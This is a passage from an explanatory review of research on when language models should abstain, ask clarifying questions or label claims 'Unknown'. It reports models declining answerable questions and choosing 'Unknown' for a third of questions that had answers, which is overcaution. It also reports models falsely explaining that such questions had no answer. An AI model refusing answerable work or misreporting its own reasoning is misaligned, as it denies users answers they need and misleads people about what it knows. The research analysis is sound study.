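The employee may be able to supply the missing information. For the 23:40 taxi, a good reply would be "Does any public transport run at that time?" To ask this, the assistant has to recognise that it can't answer the employee's question yet and identify what information would let it do so.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decline unanswerable questions and identify what is missing. One of their examples is a mathematics problem that asks for *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. A model may invent a value for *y*, or decline but ask about something irrelevant. The training rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to such questions, but most of the reward depended on whether it also identified the missing information. The training penalized it for declining questions that had an answer.

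The table gives percentages of the answerable and unanswerable questions in their test set of about 2,900.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
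| Abstain-R1 without unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with five examples in the prompt | 70.8 | 15.0 | 66.2 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

After training, the small model named the missing information more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. On answerable questions, it did better than the untrained model but about ten points worse than a version trained without unanswerable questions, which got 67.5 per cent right. Learning to ask therefore lowered its accuracy on these questions, although Liang and colleagues say that it kept its performance. Special training may not be needed, since five examples in the prompt raised the larger Qwen model's score for naming the missing information from 30.7 to 60.1 per cent. All such scores depend on another language model's judgment of whether two explanations match.

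Needless questions to users could easily outnumber useful ones. If 100 of every 1,000 user questions were unanswerable, Abstain-R1 would correctly decline about 68 of them, but it would also decline about 184 answerable questions, wasting users' time.

A system can spare users some of this by trying to resolve the problem itself. In *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Shopify, which provides software for online shops, describe an assistant in which a coordinating model passes merchants' requests to smaller specialist models. A specialist that can't do the job returns one of four reasons to the coordinator:

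- The request is ambiguous, as when a merchant wants customers who "might be interested" in buying shoes wholesale. The coordinator asks what would count as interest.
- The request is clear but information is missing, such as exactly which products the merchant means.
- The system lacks the capability. It can't filter customers by age or gender, for example, so the coordinator explains this and offers other filters.
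- The request belongs with a different specialist, in which case the coordinator passes it on without troubling the merchant.

These reasons resemble the finer labels for indeterminate claims, but another model reads and acts on them. The assistant's earlier version showed why this is useful. When a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50, it searched for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old", found none, and reported that the shop had no such customers.

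Xie and colleagues trained the specialists on 13,853 requests, including 1,086 that they should decline. On 4,000 test requests, the share of correct responses rose from 68.5 to 78.9 per cent. Just describing the four reasons in the prompt raised it to 70.5 per cent. Almost all the improvement came from the specialist that selects groups of customers, where nearly a quarter of requests called for abstention. Accuracy barely changed for the specialist in business statistics, where fewer than 2 per cent of requests called for it.

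Outside experts then reviewed 2,000 requests from June 2026 and rated 84 per cent of the new system's responses successful, compared with 71.5 per cent for the system in use. When a specialist declined a request, it was right 93 per cent of the time, but it declined only 70 per cent of the requests it should have. The merchants, who would have to answer the extra questions, did not rate the responses.

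### What a question does to the reader

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the people who answer them. They gave 180 people recruited online three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it made a recommendation. Each person received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one.

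For example, someone needed a smart lock within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves and followed their answer, but it proposed two-week delivery.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
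| Named the error in a faulty recommendation | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in naming the error. The questions made people more willing to accept recommendations, whether correct or faulty. The gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed, at 22 points without questions and 24 with them, so participants were no better at telling correct recommendations from faulty ones.

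Participants who had answered questions also accepted more recommendations when the error was in a part that the assistant had asked about (60 per cent) than when it was elsewhere (43 per cent). Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, but their design can't distinguish between them. Answering a question may make people feel that the matter is settled, or they may look less closely at a recommendation that fits what they just asked for.

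Only 17 per cent of participants agreed that answering the questions took extra effort. Participants spent less time on the recommendation afterwards, but the measurements exclude the time they spent answering, so it is unclear whether they saved time overall.

The experiment fixed the number of faulty recommendations, but a good question should reduce it. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to cut the share of faulty recommendations by more than a quarter before people accepted fewer of them. Asking for a missing bus timetable might well do that, because the answer settles the claim. The questions in the experiment were about preferences, which were unrelated to the requirement that the assistant broke. Similarly, an assistant that asks whether the employee prefers to pay by card may seem more attentive without being more accurate about the limit.

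### Leaving the work to the reader

Readers may not make the effort that labels require. This weakens the usual defence of labels, which is that they keep everything in view so readers can decide for themselves. In Do and Geyer's experiment, the orange highlights marked exactly the false facts, so participants could have judged every statement correctly by rejecting whatever was orange. They still got a third of the statements wrong. Real labels will be less accurate, and most readers will have less reason to concentrate than someone taking part in a study.

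The case for changing the answer is good when the evidence clearly contradicts a claim. If the travel policy sets the limit at 40 euros, the assistant should say 40, because showing "60 euros" with a warning beside it helps nobody. The case is weaker when the evidence is missing, because the assistant has no better claim to substitute. Asking the employee doesn't help if they don't know the limit either, and removing the claim leaves their question unanswered.

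The assistant can still write, "The travel policy doesn't mention a limit, so check with the finance department." That replaces an indeterminate claim about the limit with a supported claim about the policy. The employee learns that the evidence is missing, as they would from a label, but doesn't see a figure they might rely on. The drawback is that they have to call the finance department to find out the limit, even if 60 euros was right.

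## Does "indeterminate" reflect what the model knows?

Telling an employee that "the travel policy doesn't mention a limit" helps only if the assistant has correctly identified that the limit is missing. Most of the approaches so far require the model to detect a similar gap. A checker that writes "indeterminate" has to detect that evidence is missing, and an assistant that asks about the bus timetable has to detect that it can't answer yet. But a model might also write "unknown" just because the prompt lists it as an allowed answer.

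### Adding an "Unknown" option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested this on logic questions. In every question, the given facts either proved or disproved a hypothesis. A program generated one set of questions, FLD, whose proofs take up to 20 steps. People wrote the other set, FOLIO, in ordinary prose. Three lightweight commercial models answered 500 questions from each set, once with the options "True" and "False" and once with "Unknown" added. The table gives percentages of all questions, and the remainder are wrong answers.

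| Model and questions | Right, two options | Wrong, two options | Right, "Unknown" added | Wrong, "Unknown" added | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 21.6 | 53.0 | 4.6 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 38.1 | 23.2 | 7.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 23.5 | 54.1 | 7.3 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 13.0 | 75.4 | 5.2 | 19.4 |
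| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 15.8 | 72.0 | 5.8 | 22.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 12.0 | 79.2 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5 per cent of the questions, although it was never the right answer. Putting letters in front of the three options, or moving "Unknown" to the start or middle of the list, made little difference.

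The same option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on exam questions with four possible answers, in subjects such as science and medicine. No model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4 per cent of the questions in any set.

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with other words. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" had about the same effect. Surprisingly, "Triangular" and "Cerulean" did too, changing the rate of abstention by at most 6.2 points. One model's stated reason for choosing "Cerulean" was that it was "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that the extra option causes the abstention, regardless of its wording.

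Their prompts don't quite support that conclusion. Even with "Cerulean" as the third option, the instructions were to decide whether the hypothesis was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model that classed it as undetermined could give that answer only by choosing "Cerulean". The test shows that models will use an arbitrary word to mean "undetermined" when the instructions mention that answer and no other option fits it, but not that they would choose a meaningless option without that hint. The exam questions had no such hint, which may partly explain why the extra option mattered so little there.

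For someone designing labels, the result still rules out an easy fix. If a checker overuses "indeterminate", renaming the label is unlikely to help.

### What the models would have answered

If a model abstains on a question it could have answered correctly, its "Unknown" is misleading. To find out how often this happened, Ling and colleagues asked the models the same questions again and made them choose "True" or "False". The models answered 66.1 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

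Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses, and half of its guesses are right. If it knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, it answers *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of them correctly. Setting this equal to 0.661 gives *k* = 2 × 0.661 − 1, or about 0.32. Under these assumptions, the models knew the answers to about a third of the questions on which they had abstained.

Results varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4-nano abstained most, on 69.4 per cent of the FLD questions, and got only 52.5 per cent of those right when it had to choose. The same formula suggests that it knew about 5 per cent of those answers. It got 61.9 per cent of the FLD questions right with two options, which means it was mostly guessing, so it makes sense for it to abstain when it can. Ling and colleagues instead call its FLD results the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because it abstained on more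 questions than it had earlier got right.

In the first table, adding the "indeterminate" option removed 19.8 points of right answers and 14.7 points of wrong ones, so about 57 per cent of the answers that disappeared were right. If the models otherwise gave the same answers as before, they knew only about 15 per cent of the answers they withheld, and most of the right answers they lost had been lucky guesses.

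The second attempt probably gave a higher figure because the follow-up message revealed that an answer existed and gave the model another chance to look for it. The message included an instruction to pay more attention and a statement that the question could "be reasoned out based on objective factors". Ling and colleagues describe a third as a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions that don't reflect a lack of knowledge. But a third may overestimate how often the models had already worked out the answer when they abstained.

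Whether the extra option did harm depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised relative to abstentions. With the option, the models answered about two-thirds of the questions and got 91 per cent of those right, compared with 79 per cent when they had to answer everything. Under the earlier penalties of 10 for a mistake and 2 for an abstention, the option reduces the total penalty per hundred questions from about 207 to about 129. It would be worth having as long as the penalty for an abstention is less than about 43 per cent of the penalty for a mistake.

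This makes "Unknown" fairly useful as a warning that the model might be wrong, but less useful as a statement about the evidence, because the facts were enough to answer every one of these questions.

### When "Unknown" is the right answer

Ling and colleagues also gave the models 600 questions, from the same two sets, whose answers the facts left open. The models chose "Unknown" for 85.1 per cent of these, compared with 34.5 per cent of the questions with a definite answer, so they were far from choosing it at random.

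How much a reader can infer from the label depends on how common open questions are. The table applies these two rates to sets of questions with different shares of open ones.

| Share of questions that the evidence leaves open | Chance that an "Unknown" is right | Chance that a "True" or "False" is about an open question |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 2% |
| 25% | 45% | 7% |
| 50% | 71% | 19% |

If the policy settles nine of every ten questions that employees ask, more than three-quarters of the "Unknown" verdicts will be wrong. To judge how far to trust the label, a company needs to know both the model's test results and the share of its employees' questions that the policy settles.

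The false alarms seem to come largely from failed searches for a proof. Abstention increased with the number of steps in the proof, although it could exceed 20 per cent even for proofs of three steps or fewer. In one FLD problem, the facts prove through a chain of five statements that Kendra is "presidential". GPT-5.4-nano found the whole chain when it had two options, but when "Unknown" was also available, it looked for one of the intermediate facts, didn't find it stated, and answered "Unknown". When it again had to choose between the two options, it found a different proof.

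The label "Unknown" means that no proof exists. A model that stops searching early can truthfully report that it found no proof, but if one exists, the label "Unknown" is wrong. Someone who reads only the label can't tell whether there is no proof or the model failed to find it.

The models' own explanations don't help. When Ling and colleagues asked whether a question had been too difficult or had no answer, every model answered "no answer" at least 94.6 per cent of the time on every question set. That is consistent with having answered "Unknown", but it was always wrong because all these questions had answers.

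The researchers also argue that the models often reached the right answer in their written reasoning, then replaced it with "Unknown" in the final line. They used a small classifier to read a verdict from the reasoning. On the questions where the models abstained, the classifier found the right verdict in 40.6 per cent of cases, the opposite verdict in 37.4 per cent and neither in the rest. They acknowledge in an appendix that this is no better than an even split between right and wrong.

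Such cases are hard to judge by eye, as one of their examples shows. The premises imply that Jack is human, and state that he is "either a human or a phone". The hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The dataset's label is False, which is right if "either ... or" means that he can't be both. If he can be both, the premises don't settle whether the hypothesis is true, and GPT-5.4-nano's "Uncertain" was correct. Its response included the possibility that Jack is human but not a phone. The researchers treat this possibility as refuting the hypothesis, but it shows only that the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premises. In the terms used for the taxi policy, the claim is assumption-dependent.

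### A signal and a threshold

A model can have some information about which of its answers are doubtful and still abstain too often or too rarely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence from the threshold below which it withholds an answer.

They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 difficult factual questions with four possible answers each. It got 63.7 per cent right. They then added a fifth option for abstaining, warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question had a correct answer, but GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of them. The effect that Ling and colleagues found can therefore also occur with four-option questions, at least when the questions are hard and the prompt urges caution.

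GPT-4o abstained more often when it was less confident. Kumaran and colleagues had measured its confidence from its token probabilities in the earlier run, when it couldn't abstain. An increase of 10 points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 per cent. The difficulty and wording of the questions explained much less of the abstentions than confidence did.

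Even so, the model withheld many correct answers. Correct answers fell from 63.7 to 30.0 per cent of questions, and wrong answers fell from 36.3 to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy among the answers it still gave rose only from 63.7 to 69.1 per cent.

*AUROC* measures how well a score separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Answering only the questions with the highest token probabilities would probably have removed far more of the mistakes than GPT-4o's own choices did. Wang and colleagues found the same thing with announced penalties.

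Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They averaged its activity on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and on 25 where it did so only weakly. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model responded to new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 7.0 per cent with the strongest shift towards confidence to 66.5 per cent with the strongest shift away from it.

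This is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it abstains, but it may not be confidence in the usual sense. The researchers had selected the 50 questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining. The difference between the averages therefore partly represents a preference for abstaining, so adding or subtracting it should change how often the model abstains. Doing so had little effect on the accuracy of the answers Gemma gave. When it answered 93 per cent of the questions, it got 53.7 per cent of those right, and when it answered 33.5 per cent, it got 59.2 per cent right.

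The threshold also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In another test, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage. The prompt they used for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma until the percentage reached 80. They had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question when the percentage was set to 100.

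*Instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests, can also affect how often a model chooses "Unknown". Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 before and after this training. In the two smallest sizes, it made the model more accurate but also more likely to choose "Unknown" on questions that had an answer. The gap between the tuned and untuned versions largely closed in the two larger sizes, which have 26 and 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

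The researchers suggest that the training rewards two kinds of abstention equally. A model may decline because a question has no answer or because it can't find the answer, but the person grading it sees "I don't know" either way. The model could then learn to say this in both cases. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, but it would account for a checker that uses "indeterminate" both when evidence is missing and when a problem is hard.

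A rise in indeterminate labels therefore does not by itself show that the evidence has got worse. The company may have changed a sentence in the prompt or moved to a different model. To find out, it would have to run the new version on claims whose correct labels it already knows, including some that the evidence leaves open.

Ling and colleagues report that a partner company ran the three commercial models for them on its own computers, and that these models performed very differently from the public versions. The size of the effect may therefore differ for someone using the public versions.

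### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

So far, confidence has meant confidence that an answer is right, but a question may have no right answer. Suppose the employee asks, "Why does the company pay for taxis only on Fridays?" The policy has no such rule, but the assistant can still write a fluent explanation about Friday traffic. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, argues that one confidence score can't deal with both wrong answers and questions that have no right answer.

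Wagner gave five open models (2 to 14 billion parameters) a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. For each model, the questions fell into three groups: answerable ones that it got right, answerable ones that it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. Wagner recorded the model's confidence on each question, based on its token probabilities, and its *hidden state*, the internal numbers that it computes while reading the question. Wagner then tested how well simple classifiers could separate the groups using either the confidence or the hidden state.

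Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, depending on the model. It separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, while the model's hidden state separated them with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, average confidence was much higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but almost the same for wrong answers and unanswerable questions. The score from the hidden state was almost the same for right and wrong answers, but much lower for unanswerable questions.

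The classifier might have treated right and wrong answers alike because its training labels put them in the same group. To check, Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of training. The classifier still grouped them with the correctly answered questions, and separated them from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97.

Other tests show that most of this performance comes from the choice of questions, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that a model has a nearly perfect internal record of what it can't answer. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, for instance, are philosophical, so they contain different words from the factual ones. A classifier that used only counts of the words in each question, without a language model, reached 0.87.

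Wagner therefore turned to CREPE, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false premise. Those with and without false premises come from the same forum and period, so they are much harder to tell apart by vocabulary. The table shows the range across the five models for how well different signals separate the two groups in each dataset.

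| Signal | Unanswerable questions in SelfAware | False premises in CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Word counts | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Confidence was close to useless on the Reddit questions, because the models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. The hidden state scored highest in the table, but its score of about 0.7 was far below 0.99. A simpler way of reading the hidden state raised the score slightly, to between 0.74 and 0.78.

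A model's confidence is sometimes lower on unanswerable questions. When Wagner asked the smallest model about invented countries, its confidence separated them from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was less confident about names it had never seen. A question with a false premise about familiar things, like the one about Fridays, contains no unfamiliar name to lower the model's confidence.

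Asking a model to look for false premises doesn't solve the problem either. Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption in the question instead of answering. It challenged 74 per cent of the false premises, but also 57 per cent of the sound questions, in one case claiming that an antibiotic ointment was not an antibiotic. The 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 challenged 76 per cent of the false premises and 78 per cent of the sound questions. As with the "Unknown" option, the instruction changed how often the models objected but didn't make them better at distinguishing false premises from sound questions.

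The hidden state can help identify which questions to challenge. When Wagner used it to choose which questions received the instruction, Llama challenged 42 per cent of the false premises and 14 per cent of the sound questions. Wagner claims that this roughly triples the precision of the challenges. But precision usually means the share of challenges that are justified, which rose from 56 to 75 per cent in a test with equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions. If a quarter of the questions had false premises, as on the forum, it would rise from 30 to 50 per cent.

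### Probes for true, false and neither

A *probe* is a classifier that reads a model's hidden state. Most probes for truth have only two outcomes, true and false. Like a confidence score, this setup assumes that a claim becomes less likely to be true exactly as it becomes more likely to be false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) question that assumption in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. A model may have too little information to support either a claim or its negation, and a score of 0.5 doesn't distinguish this from an inaccurate probe.

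The researchers tested 16 open models on short statements about cities, medicines and words. Besides true and false statements, they included some that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program generated both names, and the researchers checked that neither place existed.

The first test let the older two-way probes abstain, using the conformal method described earlier. A statement counted as "neither" if the probe kept both "true" and "false" as possible verdicts or ruled out both. The probes still confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false. This is a problem for any scheme that uses the middle of a confidence scale for "indeterminate", because claims a model has no information about don't necessarily fall there.

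Asking the models directly also worked poorly because they tended to overuse one label. For example, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters chose "false" too often.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained three separate probes to recognise true statements, false statements and statements that were neither, and combined their scores. Their method looks for the words that carry the information instead of relying on the end of the sentence. It classified statements better than the two-way probes, including on subjects outside its training.

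The researchers found that the direction in the hidden state that marks true statements and the one that marks false statements are far from exact opposites. They would be exact opposites if truth and falsehood were two ends of one scale. The researchers conclude that models represent truth and falsehood differently, and have a third signal for statements that are neither.

The method may partly explain this. Each probe learned to separate one group from the other two combined. If the three groups sit at the corners of a triangle, the directions for "true" and "false" won't be opposites, even if true and false statements differ from each other along a single line. The result would then reflect where the invented statements are more than how true and false statements differ.

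It is also unclear what the third signal represents. All the "neither" statements contain made-up names, so the probe may have learned to recognise unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that these statements are only substitutes for real gaps in knowledge and need further checking. The claim "The limit is 60 euros" contains only ordinary words, so a probe that reacts to unfamiliar names would miss it.

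There is also no evidence that models use the third signal when they write. The researchers found that pushing the hidden state along the "true" direction affected correct words more than random ones, but they didn't run this test for "neither". A model could encode that it has no information about a subject and still write a confident sentence about it.

Finally, this kind of "neither" concerns what a model learned in training, whereas a checker needs to determine whether the travel policy confirms or refutes a claim.

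### Answering only when both scores are high

If wrong answers and unanswerable questions need different signals, a system can set a threshold for each. Under Wagner's rule, the system answers only if the question looks answerable and confidence in the answer is high enough. It may answer at most 15 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and at most 50 per cent of the answerable questions that it would get wrong.

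Wagner used one part of the SelfAware questions to train the scores and choose the thresholds, then kept the thresholds fixed and used a second part to test whether the rule stayed within its limits, allowing for chance. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions in the second part. If its true rate of answering such questions were 7 per cent, it would answer none of 41 about one time in twenty, so the upper estimate is 7 per cent, which is within the limit of 15 per cent.

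A third part measured coverage, defined here as the share of the model's correct answers that the rule lets through, not the share of all questions. The table gives the counts for the two largest models.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B: correct answers let through, of 16 | Within both limits? | Qwen2.5-14B: correct answers let through, of 17 | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence | 5 | Yes | 7 | No |
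| Threshold on answerability | 7 | Yes | 6 | Yes |
| Threshold on each | 12 | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| One score learned from both signals | 13 | Yes | 8 | No |

For Llama, adding the second threshold raised coverage from 0.31 to 0.75. A confidence threshold must be very strict to keep out unanswerable questions, so it also blocks many correct answers. A single score combining both signals gave slightly higher coverage than the two thresholds. Wagner argues that two thresholds are still useful when a company has to report the two kinds of mistake separately.

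The difference between 0.31 and 0.75 is only seven questions. When Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random divisions of the data, the two-threshold rule passed in 68 of them for Llama, with average coverage of 0.59. The rule failed the original test for the three smaller models. For Qwen2.5-14B, the detailed results show that both this rule and the threshold on answerability passed, although Wagner writes that only the two-threshold rule did.

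The limit on wrong answers is generous. Llama answered 42 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, so out of 100 such questions it would get 42 right and 58 wrong. A rule that let through three-quarters of the right answers and half of the wrong ones would pass about 32 right answers and 29 wrong ones. In the second part of the data, the rule let through a smaller share of the wrong answers, 3 of 18. But no model met a limit of 30 per cent, partly because there were too few questions to show that it had.

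On the Reddit questions, where the hidden state is a weaker guide, caution leaves many more sound questions unanswered. Wagner set a threshold intended to let models answer at most 15 per cent of false-premise questions. Four of the five models stayed within that limit, but they answered only 9 to 25 per cent of the sound questions.

Wagner ran all these models on a laptop, and larger ones may be better at judging what they can answer. A company that pays to use a commercial model usually can't read its hidden state. The company could instead ask the model whether it can answer and use the reply as the second score, but on the Reddit questions that reply was at best a weak guide, with an AUROC of no more than 0.66.

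## How abstention is scored and what the scores reward

Blocking doubtful answers makes sense only if a wrong answer is worse than "I don't know". But most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so developers who train models to do well on them have a reason to make those models guess.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose the assistant has a 60 per cent chance of being right if it tells the employee that the taxi limit is 60 euros. Under plain accuracy scoring, answering earns 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Even with a 1 per cent chance of being right, answering would earn 0.01 points on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the better choice under this scoring, however unsure the assistant is.

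"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

Their remedy is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence above which a model should answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average. Multiplying this by 1 − *t* leaves *p* − *t*, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*.

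For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.)

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, plain accuracy | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| No answer given | 0 | 0 |

This marking scheme applies Chow's rule. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. At a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, so the score is plain accuracy.

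Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. If the penalty is hidden, the instructions don't establish whether a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right should answer, and the ranking depends partly on which penalty each developer assumed. They also want the main tests to change, rather than just separate tests for invented answers. A developer gains little from a better score on a specialist test if the same caution lowers the model's score on nine popular ones.

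Zong et al. and Wang et al. found that models hardly changed their behaviour when a prompt announced the penalties, so new instructions would do little for current models. The proposal is more promising as a way to give developers a reason to train models to follow the stated threshold.

The scheme also has no category for an answer such as "between 50 and 70 euros", or for a question about the bus timetable. Kalai and colleagues accept that a response can be something other than right, wrong or "I don't know", but argue that three categories are better than two.

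### Two models that change places

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 70 right. Model B answers 60, gets 54 right and abstains on the other 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 70% | 54% | A |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 30% | 6% | B |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 30% | 10% | B |
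| Total score with a penalty of 1/3 | 60 | 52 | A |
| Total score with a penalty of 1 | 40 | 48 | B |
| Total score with a penalty of 3 | −20 | 36 | B |

The two models tie when the penalty is two-thirds of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.4. A test report should give the number of right, wrong and withheld answers so that readers can work out the score for any other penalty.

None of these measures shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain. If model A withheld 40 answers at random, it would be left with about 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Its wrong answers would fall from 30 to 18 per cent of all questions, and its score with a penalty of 3 would rise from −20 to −12, even though it had not identified which of its answers were doubtful.

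### Comparing models at equal coverage

A comparison is fairer when both models answer the same number of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* for comparing models trained to abstain with models that have a confidence cut-off. Lowering the cut-off increases coverage (the share of questions answered) and usually *risk* (the share of those answers that are wrong). Plotting risk against coverage gives a *risk–coverage curve*.

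Suppose model A also gives each answer a confidence score. Keeping only its most confident answers might give these results.

| Questions answered, out of 100 | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 80 | 12 | 15% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% |

When each model gives 60 answers, model A gets 57 right and 3 wrong, while model B gets 54 right and 6 wrong. Model A is now better on every measure in the earlier table. It seemed to answer too often only because no cut-off had been set for it.

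The *area under the risk–coverage curve* summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. Joining the points with straight lines, and assuming no risk at zero coverage, gives an area of 0.075 for model A. The area gives equal weight to every level of coverage, even though a company that needs answers to most of its employees' questions gains nothing from low risk at 10 per cent coverage.

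A model that has learned to abstain by itself usually provides only one point rather than a risk-coverage curve. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the cut-off of the model it is compared with until both answer the same share of questions, then compare their risk.

### Scoring abstention on unanswerable questions

Risk and coverage concern wrong answers. When a test includes questions with no definite answer, testers usually measure whether the model abstains on those questions and only those. *Abstention recall* is the share of these unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. *Abstention precision* is the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. Their F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

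On a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, a model that abstains on 60 of the unanswerable questions and 15 of the answerable ones has a recall of 0.60, a precision of 60/75 = 0.80 and an F1 of 0.69. A model that abstains on everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The second model is useless, yet its F1 is almost as good, so testers should also report the accuracy of the answers.

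*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets to test abstention on a wide range of questions. It groups the unanswerable questions by six reasons to abstain, which the table illustrates with new examples.

| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | "What will a taxi cost in 2060?" |
| The question has a false premise | "Why does the company pay for taxis only on Fridays?" |
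| The model's knowledge may be out of date | "What is the taxi limit now?", after a recent change |
| The answer is subjective | "Is a taxi nicer than a night bus?" |
| The context lacks a necessary fact | "Will the company pay at 23:40?", with no timetable |
| The user's intention is unclear | "Can I claim for it?" |

For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A model that still produces a number must have invented the missing facts.

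A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply is an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues report that its verdicts were correct for 88 per cent of a sample labelled by people. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the figure as 82.3 per cent in *TIAR*. If a judge with 88 per cent accuracy is as likely to misjudge an abstention as an answer, a real difference of 10 points between two models appears as 7.6 points. Small differences in the published scores therefore mean little, especially if the judge is more accurate on one model's style than another's.

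The benchmark also defines abstention broadly enough to include caveats and partial answers, so the reply "Probably 60 euros, but I can't confirm it" could count as an abstention.

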